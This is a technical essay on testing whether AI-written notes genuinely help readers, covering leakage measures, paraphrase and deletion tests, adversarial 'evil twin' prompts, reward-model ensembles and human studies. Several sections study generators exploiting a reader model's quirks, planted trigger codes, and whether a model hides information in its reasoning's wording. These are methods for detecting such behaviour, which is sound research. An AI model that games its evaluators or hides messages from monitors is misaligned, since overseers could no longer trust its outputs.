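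Averaging the two groups reduces the weight of leaked answers but doesn't remove it, because a leaking explanation still gets credit for the gain from the leak. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) showed that explanations that merely restate the answer got quite high leakage-adjusted scores. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, one such explanation was "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

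Chen and colleagues therefore use the empty restatement as the baseline:

REV = log p(answer | explanation and restatement) − log p(answer | restatement)

An explanation scores above zero only if it makes the answer more probable than the restatement did. This measure ranked people's explanations highest and empty ones low. One difficulty is that the restatement contains the answer. If the scoring model gave the answer a probability of one after reading the restatement, even an excellent explanation could not raise it further. *RORA* (2024) builds on the same kind of comparison.

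More recently, Roytburg and colleagues checked for stated answers and also measured how evenly a reader's first successes were spread over different points in an author's reasoning. An author that always gives the answer in its opening line scores badly on this measure. But one that gives it away at a different point each time would score well, so the measure can't replace the check for stated answers.

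How a text helps also depends on what the reader is allowed to do, because the same text can give the answer to a reader that only copies and help another to work it out. When Cheng and colleagues let their readers continue the reasoning, 88% of first successes on the maths problems came before the text had stated the answer. Some of those readers might have succeeded without the text, but partial reasoning did improve results on average.

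Partial leaks are harder to detect. The answer to one of the logic puzzles has many components. On average, readers that had to answer directly had seen 83% of them when they first succeeded, often before the complete answer appeared. Readers that could continue reasoning needed only 38%.

Whether stating an answer is a problem depends on the task, just as usable information depends on the audience. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage as a tutor giving away an answer or a decisive calculation without authorisation, or narrowing the problem so far that the student no longer has to work out the key step. The same text can be appropriate in a worked solution. Someone who reads the notes on a long report only to find last year's profit is best served by the figure itself. But if the notes are meant to help people understand the report, the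 developer has to test the notes on questions that the generator couldn't have predicted.

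## Finding which parts of a text produce one reader's gain

When notes help one model far more than they help other readers, something in the notes suits that model. To find out what, a researcher can change one feature of the notes, keep everything else the same and test the model again. If its score falls, that feature was probably contributing to the gain.

These are the main methods, from the crudest to the most detailed:

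| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What a drop in score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete words or sentences | One part goes missing | The rest of the text | The reader used that part |
| Shuffle | The order | The words | The reader relied on the order |
| Paraphrase | The wording | The facts and the length | The reader relied on particular words |
| Replace the content | The facts | The style and the length | The reader used the facts |
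| Gradients | Nothing (the method estimates the effect of a tiny change to each token) | The text and the reader | An estimated drop marks a token that the answer is sensitive to |
| Alter activations | Numbers inside the reader | The text | The effect passes through those numbers |

Anyone can use the first four methods on any reader, including people. The last two require access to a model's internals.

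Gradients are quick to compute, but they only approximate the effect of deleting or swapping a token, because such a change is not tiny. AutoPrompt therefore uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then tests the shortlisted ones.

Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it reads. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps in a model's written reasoning and examines activations at several depths to see how the effect develops. A researcher could also run the reader on the original notes and on a paraphrase, then copy some activations from the first run into the second. If this restores the points lost by paraphrasing, the copied activations carry what the original wording contributed.

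### A paraphrase test, worked through

Suppose the tuning reader scores 50 without notes, 70 with the optimised notes and 58 with a faithful paraphrase of them. The notes gained it 20 points and the paraphrase keeps 8, so the other 12 seem to depend on the wording. The researcher then repeats the test with another model and with people. Here are some invented results:

| Reader | No notes | Optimised notes | Paraphrase | Gain lost |
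|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning reader | 50 | 70 | 58 | 12 of 20 |
| Another model | 48 | 58 | 57 | 1 of 10 |
| People | 40 | 48 | 47 | 1 of 8 |

Only the tuning reader loses much of its gain, which suggests that the gain depended on a quirk of that model. If the other model had also lost most of its gain while people kept theirs, the gain would probably depend on something that models share. If people had lost most of their gain too, the paraphrase might be bad, perhaps because it left out a fact or replaced a precise term with a vague one. Checking this would require comparing the two versions fact by fact.

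Even a good paraphrase may lower the score by a few points, so the researcher should also paraphrase the untrained generator's notes. If those notes raise the tuning reader's score to 62 and their paraphrase raises it to 59, then paraphrasing normally lowers the score by about 3 points, and about 9 of the 12 points are specific to the optimised notes.

The 8 points that survive could still come from leaked answers, which any faithful paraphrase would repeat.

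The model that writes the paraphrase shouldn't see the questions, because it might add answers or emphasise the relevant facts. It can also add information by accident, for instance by finishing an incomplete calculation in the notes. The model's style might also help the reader. In *Shape of Thought*, a language model paraphrased reasoning that people had written, and training on the paraphrases improved performance. A benefit like this could hide part of the loss the researcher is looking for.

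A reliable test needs more than one paraphrase and a few questions. With 100 questions, the 12-point loss has a margin of error of about 13 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples. Comparing the versions question by question usually narrows that margin, and using 400 questions would halve it. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use what they remember about a user, reworded 50 of its test cases. One model's failure rate fell from 70% to 64% and another's rose from 68% to 76%, although the rewording was meant to preserve the meaning.

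Using several paraphrases shows how much wording alone matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used several wordings of each kind of pressure on a model to change its answer. Differences between kinds of pressure were 2.1 times as large as differences between wordings of the same kind. With only one wording of each kind, some of the apparent differences between kinds would have come from the wording.

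Showing that paraphrasing does no harm also requires a test sensitive enough to detect harm. *EngTrace* (2025) reworded engineering problems and calculated the smallest change in accuracy it could reliably detect, which was at most 4.4 points for most models but 7.9 for one. It used only problems that could be paraphrased without loss, whereas notes will often include definitions or legal terms that can't be reworded without changing their meaning.

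### Paraphrasing a model's own reasoning

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hiding information in how it worded or formatted its reasoning, for example by choosing a bulleted list over a numbered one. The researchers took 10,000 pieces of correct maths reasoning from an early version of the model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies were almost equally accurate on a maths benchmark, so the original wording seems to have contributed little.

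They trained new copies because paraphrasing the reasoning while the model was still working seemed to distract it. Even without paraphrasing, asking the model to write its reasoning in blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%. A reader can therefore do worse with an altered text just because the text is unfamiliar. Deletion has the same problem, since training on reasoning with 20% of the words missing hurt a smaller model considerably, whether the words were removed from the original reasoning or from the paraphrases.

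Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, look at the probability a model gives to its original answer after someone paraphrases its reasoning:

score = (log p(paraphrase) − log p(original)) ÷ −(log p(paraphrase) + log p(original))

Here p(original) is the answer's probability after the original reasoning, and p(paraphrase) is its probability after the paraphrase. If the paraphrase lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is −0.84. If the probability stays the same, the score is 0.

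This can detect losses that a count of right answers would miss, but can also make trivial losses look serious. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 gives a score of −0.34, although the model would hardly ever change its answer. Researchers should also report the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also tested their measures on models with known faults. They trained one model to reason in a code that replaced numerals and key terms, and another to write reasoning about an unrelated task before giving its answer. They report that their measures detected these faults and told them apart. A researcher could run the same kind of check for notes by training a reader to choose B whenever it sees "amber kite", optimising notes against that reader and seeing whether a paraphrase test exposes the code. If the test misses a planted code, then finding nothing in real notes is only weak evidence that they contain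 none.

### The words in AutoPrompt's prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues analysed AutoPrompt's five-token prompts to find out why some worked on more models than others. They tuned some prompts on a single model. For others, one model proposed tokens and a second chose among them. The best pair, with BERT base proposing and T5 large choosing, produced prompts that did better on most other models than those tuned on BERT base alone. The researchers expected such prompts to contain more real words and to depend less on word order:

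| Models used in tuning | Real English words (%) | Accuracy kept after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 81.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 68.8 | 32.4 |
| T5 large | 71.9 | 36.0 |
| BERT base, then T5 large | 86.0 | 27.9 |
| BERT base, then GPT-2 medium | 88.6 | 24.5 |
| T5 large, then GPT-2 medium | 73.3 | 35.8 |

Real words might help prompts work on other models, because different models can split an invented word like "slalomgraphers" into different tokens. The best pair used more real words than BERT base alone. But BERT base with GPT-2 medium used the most, and its prompts worked barely better on other models than those from BERT base alone. By the same test, 99.4% of the words in human-written prompts were real.

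The evidence on word order is no clearer. Shuffling the words removed most of the accuracy of every set, so the prompts depended on word order as well as word choice. The best pair's prompts kept 27.9% of their accuracy and BERT base's kept 23.0%, but results varied by 6 or 7 points between shuffles, so this difference could be chance. T5 large's prompts kept the largest share, but they were among the worst on other models.

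Deleting one token at a time showed that BERT base's prompts relied heavily on the last token. For example, the prompt for an organisation's location ended in "headquartered in". The best pair's prompts also relied most on their final tokens, but less heavily.

Rakotonirina and colleagues had also expected prompts that transferred well to be closer in meaning to human-written ones, but the best pair's prompts were less clearly related to human-written prompts than BERT base's were. They say it isn't clear that any of the differences they found causes better transfer. A direct test would be to take prompts that transfer poorly, change only one property, such as the share of real words, and see whether they then work on more models.

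### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for gibberish that has the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt. They collected 100 of the model's responses to the ordinary prompt, then searched for a string that made those responses as likely as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", they found a string beginning with "Produ" and ending with "cation of stars efect".

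They measured how differently a model responds to the two prompts:

distance = average of [log p(response | original prompt) − log p(response | new prompt)]

The average is over responses to the original prompt, and a distance of zero means that each response is as likely under one prompt as under the other. The gibberish had a distance of 4.4. GPT-4's reconstruction of the prompt from the responses, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a distance of 16.3. So a sensible rewording can change a model's behaviour more than gibberish does, which is another reason to measure the usual effect of paraphrasing.

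The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins tuned on Vicuna 7B to various models of the time, and GPT-4 judged whether the responses answered the original prompts. It gave the top rating to 71 of Vicuna 7B's responses, 75 of Gemini Pro's, 62 of GPT-4's own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Ordinary English probably explains some of this transfer, because the search started from GPT-4's readable guesses and often kept words such as "stars" and "soil".

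The researchers replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token to see which ones mattered. This usually changed the model's behaviour more for the twins than for ordinary prompts, and in several models, replacing almost any token in a twin had some effect. They concluded that even the strange-looking tokens were important.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the model Pythia 6.9B continue with one exact phrase. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation, and about a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary. They then tried 10,000 substitutes for each remaining token. About 76% of these tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, though a prompt's last token could almost never be replaced.

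The two studies probably disagree because they used different tests. Melamed and colleagues tried a single, unusual replacement and measured any shift in the probabilities. The 2024 study tried thousands of replacements but checked only whether the continuation stayed the same, which can happen even when its probability falls. A test with ten multiple-choice questions can miss such changes too. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the reader may still choose that answer, and the sentence will seem to have had no effect.

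Results from one model may not hold for another either. Melamed and colleagues found that shuffling disturbed the ordinary prompt more than its twin in nearly every pair on the Pythia models, but in only 25% of pairs on Mistral 7B.

The 2024 study also ran its deletion test on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. On average, 61% of the tokens could be deleted without changing the model's continuation. So even in text that nobody has optimised, many words can be unnecessary for the model, though people may still need them.

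People can partly tell which tokens matter. The study's four authors marked the tokens that seemed important for the continuation, and these had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But they had already seen the continuation, so this doesn't show that someone could spot a quirk from the notes alone.

### Keeping the style and replacing the content

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and a correct path. For some models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so each record had the right format but described a different maze.

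On new mazes of the kind used in training, models trained without any records solved 10.0%, those trained with the correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped records solved 83.3%. Among models trained for a different kind of maze, those trained with correct records solved 56.2% and those trained with swapped records solved 89.1%. The records clearly helped, but not by describing how to solve the specific maze the model was given.

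When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell at first, then rose as they swapped more. They suggest that the records need to be consistent rather than correct.

*Shape of Thought* gives two other reasons why flawed reasoning can be good training material. The reasoning may resemble what the model would write anyway, and it often contains some valid steps. Neither reason fits these maze models well, because they started from random weights and so had no style of their own to match, and the swapped records belonged to other mazes.

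The models in the experiment were trained on the records, so the results are only weak evidence about notes that a frozen model reads. They do show that a text can help even when its apparent content is unrelated to the problem. To test whether this also happens with notes, the reader can be given notes on a different report, written in the same style. If these raise its score almost as much, little of the gain comes from the facts in the original notes.

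The choice of replacement matters. Anthropic trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000, instead of reasoning, before answering maths problems, and the model did badly. Extra text alone therefore wasn't enough, but counting differs from reasoning in both style and content. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces a model's whole reasoning with three dots, because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. The task matters too, since *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that inserting mistakes into models' reasoning affected their answers much more on some tasks than on others.

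### Parts that work together

Deleting one sentence at a time can mislead when sentences overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two sentences in the notes both give last year's profit, and knowing it raises the reader's score by 10 points. Deleting either sentence leaves the score unchanged, so both look useless, but deleting both lowers it by 10 points. Now suppose instead that one sentence gives revenue, the other gives costs, and the reader needs both to work out the profit. Deleting either one lowers the score by the full 10 points, so together the two sentences seem to be worth 20.

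A common remedy is to add the sentences in every possible order and average what each contributes. This gives each sentence 5 points in both examples, so the total is right. But the averages don't show whether the two sentences repeat each other or need each other. Testing the sentences separately and together shows which is the case.

### What would count as finding the cause

Suppose a researcher deletes each of 50 sentences in turn, and the reader's score drops most without a sentence containing "amber kite". The largest of 50 drops is probably partly luck, so the researcher should first repeat that deletion with new questions. Replacing only those two words with others of similar meaning would then show whether the reader relies on the exact words.

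The best evidence would come from adding the words to other notes. If the reader has learned to choose B after "amber kite", putting the phrase into notes on an unrelated report should make it choose B more often, even when the right answer is C. The phrase shouldn't affect people or models without the quirk. If removing the phrase makes the effect disappear and adding it elsewhere makes the effect reappear, the researcher has good reason to say that the phrase is the cause.

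With access to the model's weights, researchers could also look for the activations that change when the phrase appears. If blocking that change removes the preference for B without affecting the model's other answers, they also learn something about how the quirk works.

Many gains won't have such a simple cause. The 12 points lost in the paraphrase test might come from dozens of small wording choices whose individual effects are too small to measure. The researcher could still say how much of the gain depends on wording and which readers it affects, but couldn't identify the part responsible.

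## Training with several readers and testing on others

A developer can try to stop the generator from learning a quirk, instead of looking for it after training. If three models read every set of notes, a phrase that works on only one of them earns less reward. How much less depends on how the developer combines the three gains into one score.

### Combining the readers' gains

The simplest score is the average gain. A more cautious one is the gain of whichever reader benefits least. A compromise takes the average and subtracts a penalty when the readers' gains differ:

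penalised gain = average gain − λ × variance of the gains

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use the same three rules to combine reward models, and λ = 0.5 worked best in one of their experiments. The table applies that value to invented gains, in questions answered, for three readers:

| Draft of the notes | A | B | C | Average | Worst | Penalised |
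|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: helps all three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2: exploits A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | −2.1 |
| 3: good, but C can't do the task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4: poor, and C can't do the task | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

Averaging ranks draft 2, which exploits A, above draft 1, because A's large gain outweighs what B and C lose. The other two rules rank draft 1 higher. Coste and colleagues point out that taking the lowest score protects against exploitation as long as at least one member of the group doesn't overestimate the text, while averaging gives no such protection.

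In drafts 3 and 4, one reader, C, gains nothing from either draft, and only the average gain correctly ranks draft 3 higher. The worst gain is zero for both, so it gives the generator no signal that draft 3 is much better for A and B. The penalised gain favours draft 4, because draft 3 helps A and B more and so widens the gap between them and C.

Choosing by the median of the three gains selects the better draft in both comparisons, but it would fail if two of the readers shared the quirk. Another remedy is to standardise each reader's scores within the group of drafts before averaging them, so that A's 8 counts only as better than A's score for the other draft. B's and C's scores then outweigh A's on draft 2, and C's scores don't affect the choice between drafts 3 and 4. But a reader whose scores vary only by chance would count as much as one whose scores reflect real differences between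 the drafts.

The reader that benefits least may already know most of the answers rather than being weak. The smallest gain across readers would then stay low however good the notes were.

Running three readers also takes about three times as much compute as running one. One alternative that uses less compute is to pick one reader at random for each report and have it read all the drafts of that report. Over many reports, this rewards roughly the average gain, but it can't reward the worst gain or penalise disagreement, because each report has only one reader.

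### What groups of reward models did

The best evidence on these rules comes from 2023 experiments with reward models, which score how good a text seems rather than using it for a task. The problem is similar because a generator trained against one reward model learns to exploit that model's errors. Researchers hoped that a group of reward models (an ensemble) would be harder to exploit.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for people, supplying the preferences that the small models learned from and judging the final outputs. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the chosen responses eventually got worse, as judged by the large model, if the ensemble picked by average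 score, but not if it picked by the lowest or the penalised score.

In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent the problem, and performance dropped noticeably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

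This made it possible to compare ensembles built from one original model with ensembles built from several. In one test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the summary chosen by a single reward model to an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% when five reward models from the same original model chose the summary, and to 90% when the five came from different original models. Using average, median or penalised scores made little difference, but using the lowest score did somewhat worse overall.

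Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the researchers rewarded quality, and lost their numbers when they rewarded factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so no way of combining the scores could have prevented them.

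Later work still uses these rules. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes both the lowest score and the variance penalty. According to the survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), some ensembles now save computing power by having their members share most of one network. Judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' results, these members probably also share more of their errors.

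### One model proposes and another chooses

The readers can also have different roles in training. Rakotonirina and colleagues had one model propose AutoPrompt's tokens and a second choose among them, so a token that suited only the first model would be less likely to be kept.

They tried three pairs. These are the average percentages of facts completed correctly by all 15 models, including the ones used for tuning:

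| Model that proposes | Model that chooses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | BERT base | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 medium | 18.9 |
| T5 large | T5 large | 18.9 |
| BERT base | T5 large | 29.5 |
| BERT base | GPT-2 medium | 27.0 |
| T5 large | GPT-2 medium | 16.0 |

The fairest test of the best pair leaves out BERT base and T5 large, because the prompts were tuned on them. The other 13 models averaged 20.5% with human-written prompts, 24.7% with prompts tuned on BERT base alone, and 27.4% with the pair's prompts. Adding T5 large therefore raised the gain over human-written prompts from 4.1 points to 6.9. Eleven of the 13 models improved, and the two that got worse were the other BERT models. BERT base itself fell from 50.1% to 41.1% because the pair's prompts fit it less closely.

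The other pairs of models don't give much support to the idea that T5 large filtered out BERT base's quirks. When GPT-2 medium chose instead, the average hardly changed. When T5 large proposed and GPT-2 medium chose, the prompts did worse than those tuned on either model alone.

BERT base may simply be good at proposing tokens. T5 large scored 44.5% with prompts it had chosen from BERT base's proposals, compared with 42.0% with prompts it had both proposed and chosen. The 2.5-point gain can't come from removing quirks that help T5 large, since those would have raised its score. The gain suggests that the pair searched better, and better search may also explain part of the benefit to other models.

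When picking the pairs, Rakotonirina and colleagues deliberately ignored how well each model's prompts transferred. But anyone who chooses the best pair from this table is selecting it using results from all 15 models, and would need to test it on new models to find out how well it transfers.

### Reasoning written by several models

Pal and colleagues divided the work of writing reasoning in a similar way. Two models each propose three continuations of up to 15 tokens. A third model adds the one that is least surprising under its own predictions, and the process repeats until the reasoning is finished. Reasoning written this way made readers agree more often than any single model's reasoning did.

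Training with several readers did little for accuracy. On the clinical calculations, the five readers averaged 38% to 40% with the three combinations the researchers tried, and 37% to 39% with reasoning from one of the three stronger models. On the task of working out an instruction from examples, every combination scored 0.60, as did GPT-OSS by itself.

Most of the readers had also helped to write the reasoning they were reading. In the most accurate combination, QwQ and DAPO proposed and GPT-OSS chose, which left only Nemotron and OpenThinker as held-out readers. With this combination's reasoning, Nemotron answered 39% of the clinical questions correctly, compared with 34% with the best single model's reasoning. OpenThinker answered 37% correctly, compared with 44% with GPT-OSS's reasoning. With 100 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

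The effect on accuracy was probably weak because the third model selected for predictability. A sentence that is predictable to several models tends to lead them to the same answer, whether or not it is right. For notes, the model making the choice should instead answer questions using each candidate and keep the one that helps most.

### Why ten readers are not ten checks

Suppose the notes are for people, and a developer uses each model's gain from a draft to estimate how much people would gain. Averaging these estimates over more models reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share.

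If the errors of n readers all have the same variance, σ², and every pair of readers has a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With independent readers, r is zero and this is just σ² ÷ n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent readers that would do as well as the n correlated ones:

effective number of readers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

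Ten readers with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6. Here are some other cases:

| Readers | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many readers the developer adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between the readers' errors. Three readers with a correlation of 0.3 give a higher effective number than 100 with a correlation of 0.6, so it is better to look for a different kind of reader before adding another of the same kind. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, which would put the limit at about 2.4 if errors in judging responses resemble errors in predicting what helps people.

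Calculating the right r requires results from people on at least some of the drafts. When two models both gain a lot from a draft, the draft may be good or the models may share an error, and model results alone can't show which.

During training, even 1.6 may be an overestimate. The formula assumes a fixed set of drafts, but a generator keeps producing new ones that score higher, and some may do so by exploiting an error that all the readers share. The assistant that learned to answer in lists did so even though five reward models were checking it.

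### Varied partners and simulated users

None of these experiments rewarded a generator for several readers' success at a task and then gave its text to people. The closest precedent is *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which trained programs to play a computer cooking game where two players must coordinate to deliver soup. A program trained only with copies of itself learns habits that confuse anyone else, much as a generator can learn one reader's quirks.

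Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 partners separately, each with a different random seed. It saves a copy of each partner at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. The program then learns to play with all 96 copies, which stay frozen, so it has to adapt to them.

To see which kind of variety mattered, the researchers removed the two earlier stages from some versions and varied the partners' network architectures in others. These are the average numbers of soups delivered with three kinds of partner that hadn't taken part in training:

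| Training partners | With a model of a human player | With new self-taught partners | With untrained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied architectures | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three stages, varied architectures | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

In the cooking game, varying the partners' skill helped far more than varying their architecture, which added nothing once skill varied. If the same is true of readers, a panel of five equally capable models from five developers lacks the most useful kind of variety. However, playing a cooking game is very different from reading notes. An untrained language model also can't read, so the weaker readers would have to come from later in training.

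The researchers then recruited 114 people to play with the finished programs. People scored higher with the program trained by Fictitious Co-Play than with any of three alternatives, and preferred it. One alternative had practised in a population of 32 partners that all learned together. Strouse and colleagues say that such partners tend to end up playing alike, so the effective number of different partners was small.

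Another alternative program was trained with a model of human play. It did worse than the program trained without human data. This seems to contradict the experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which an assistant trained with a simulated user did better when that user had learned from people's messages than when it was a role-playing model. The amount of data may explain the difference. The model of human play learned from half of a set of 25 recorded games, while the simulated user learned from a large collection of real conversations.

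Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. These are the average ratings out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the model of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second model of real users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

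The second model of real users was trained on conversations from a different period with different chatbots, and was not used to train either assistant. The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points when tested with the role-player but only 12 with this second model. The other assistant gained about the same amount with every simulated user. A developer without access to people could have used this table to choose between the assistants, and the human study later gave the same result.

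But going by the table, training with the role-player would also have seemed to improve the assistant's score by 12 points, although people had no clear preference between that assistant and the untrained one. One reason may be that the same two judge models gave the ratings in training and in this test, so any quirks they had were present in both, even though the simulated users changed. All the simulated users also came from the same base model.

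Giving one model several personalities is an easy substitute for using several readers. In one version, Suh and colleagues gave the role-player a new personality description for each conversation, such as being impatient. On a benchmark of real requests, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 61% of the time, up from 55% with the basic role-player. But a version that started each conversation with a real person's opening message did about as well (60%), and the model of real users did better than both (68%).

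Training with a single model playing the user can still produce an assistant people like. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o mini playing the users. They scored each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. The score combined task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question could therefore score highly if it led to a better document later.

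They then had 201 people write a document with the help of one assistant each. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people took 10.4% less time. People were also faster with the trained assistant than with a version that was only told to ask questions, which tended to ask too many. The participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show that an outside reader would have found them better.

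Suh and colleagues modelled their human study on the one in *CollabLLM*, but found no benefit from a role-playing user. The difference may come from the reward, which measured task success and length in *CollabLLM* but consisted only of judges' ratings in Suh and colleagues' experiment. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in their models and in how people compared the assistants. If it is right, measuring success better can matter as much as choosing a better reader.

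### Choosing the panel for the final test

Each reader used in training leaves one fewer for testing. With six models from three developers, one option is to train with one model from each developer and test on the other three. Training with two developers' models and testing on the third's is a harder test, because no test reader is then closely related to a training reader. A model that learned by imitating another belongs on the same side of the split as the original, even if a different developer released it.

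A test reader's training data matters as well as its developer. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their outputs with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and also with PaLM 2, which hadn't seen that data. PaLM 2's evaluations more often showed outputs getting worse as training went on. Results from Suh and colleagues suggest that training data and developer also matter for any judge that scores the readers' answers. The test also needs questions that the generator hasn't seen, to rule out leaked answers.

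Keeping the panel held out also means not using it to decide when to stop training, which version of the generator to keep or which λ to use. Strouse and colleagues used their held-out partners to choose which programs to test on people. That was a sensible way to save money, but it left the human players as the only partners who had not been used for selection.

Reusing a test panel gradually turns it into a training panel, even if nobody intends this. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a generator that are all equally good, and the panel's average gain has a standard error of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. If the developer then tests 20 variations of that version on the same panel, they will be compared with that inflated score.

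A developer can use one panel of readers for everyday decisions and reserve another for a single test at the end. The results should list each reader's gain separately, because an average gain of 6 points could mean 6 for every reader, or 18 for one reader in three and none for the others.

If the text is for people, the final panel should include them, and good results from models can't make up for bad results from people. The rule about reuse also applies to people. A developer who tries five versions on people and keeps the best one needs new participants to measure how much it helps.

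## How to test on people whether a text helps

Suppose a generator's notes have raised the scores of the tuning reader and several held-out models, and the developer wants to know whether they also help people. The basic experiment is the same as with a model, but it needs more planning because people remember what they read, get tired, differ in skill and may hand the task to a chatbot.

The developer should decide what the test is meant to find out before collecting any answers. For example, it might test whether people who read the tuned notes answer more questions about a report correctly than people who read notes from the untrained generator. The main outcome would then be the share of correct answers, with the time people take as a secondary outcome. Only the first answer to each question should count, as in Balepur and colleagues' study of plans, because people who can keep guessing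 will eventually get a multiple-choice question right.

### Choosing what people read

The study needs four groups, or arms:

| Arm | What comparing it with the tuned notes measures |
|---|---|
| No notes | Whether the tuned notes are any use |
| Untuned notes | What training added |
| Tuned notes | |
| Notes by a good human writer | Whether the generator beats the obvious alternative |

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why the second arm matters. In one experiment, people judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. People with no help got 46% right, those who saw a simulated AI's recommendation got 68%, and those who also saw an explanation of it got 74%. Without the middle group, the explanations would have seemed to raise accuracy by up to 28 points instead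 of 6.

The human writer should have the same length limit and know what the notes are for, but should not see the questions. If the audience could read the report instead of the notes, the report is worth adding as a fifth arm.

Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons. Even if all the arms were equally good, at least one comparison would have about a 20% chance of being statistically significant. The developer should therefore name the main comparison in advance.

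### Assigning people and questions

A computer should assign each person to an arm of the study at random. In Planorama, the results without a supplied plan came from people who had chosen to write their own. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these people were probably self-confident, so the comparison with everyone else mixes the effect of the plans with differences between the people.

In the notes study, each person could read notes on two reports and answer ten questions about each. Every question should appear equally often in every arm, but no one should answer the same question twice.

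The study also needs many reports, perhaps 40 in all. With only two, thousands of answers could show that the tuned notes help with those two reports but not that they would help with a third.

People also improve with practice. Planorama's participants became faster and more accurate as they went on. Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each person to ten games of GuessWhich because players might do better just from getting to know the answering model. Kirchner and colleagues limited their contractors to four hours and never told them whether their judgements were right. For the notes, giving each person a practice report and then the other reports in random order should be enough to keep practice from favouring one arm.

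### Which reports, questions and errors to include

The developer should test people on a random sample of new reports, not on the reports where the tuning reader did best. Some of those high scores were lucky, and others may depend on the quirks that the study is trying to detect.

The developer can check whether people succeed with the same texts as the model by testing them on equal numbers of the model's successes and failures, as Dessì and colleagues did with captions in 2022. The developer then needs to reweight the average gain to match the full collection. CLIP had succeeded with 28% of ClipCap's captions. If people had gained 10 points from those captions and 2 points from the rest, the average gain would have been 6 points in the half-and-half sample but 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 2, or about 4 points, over the full collection.

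The questions must also leave people room to improve. Balepur and colleagues kept questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, but people may already be able to answer those. The developer could have a separate group answer the candidate questions without notes, then drop those that almost everyone gets right.

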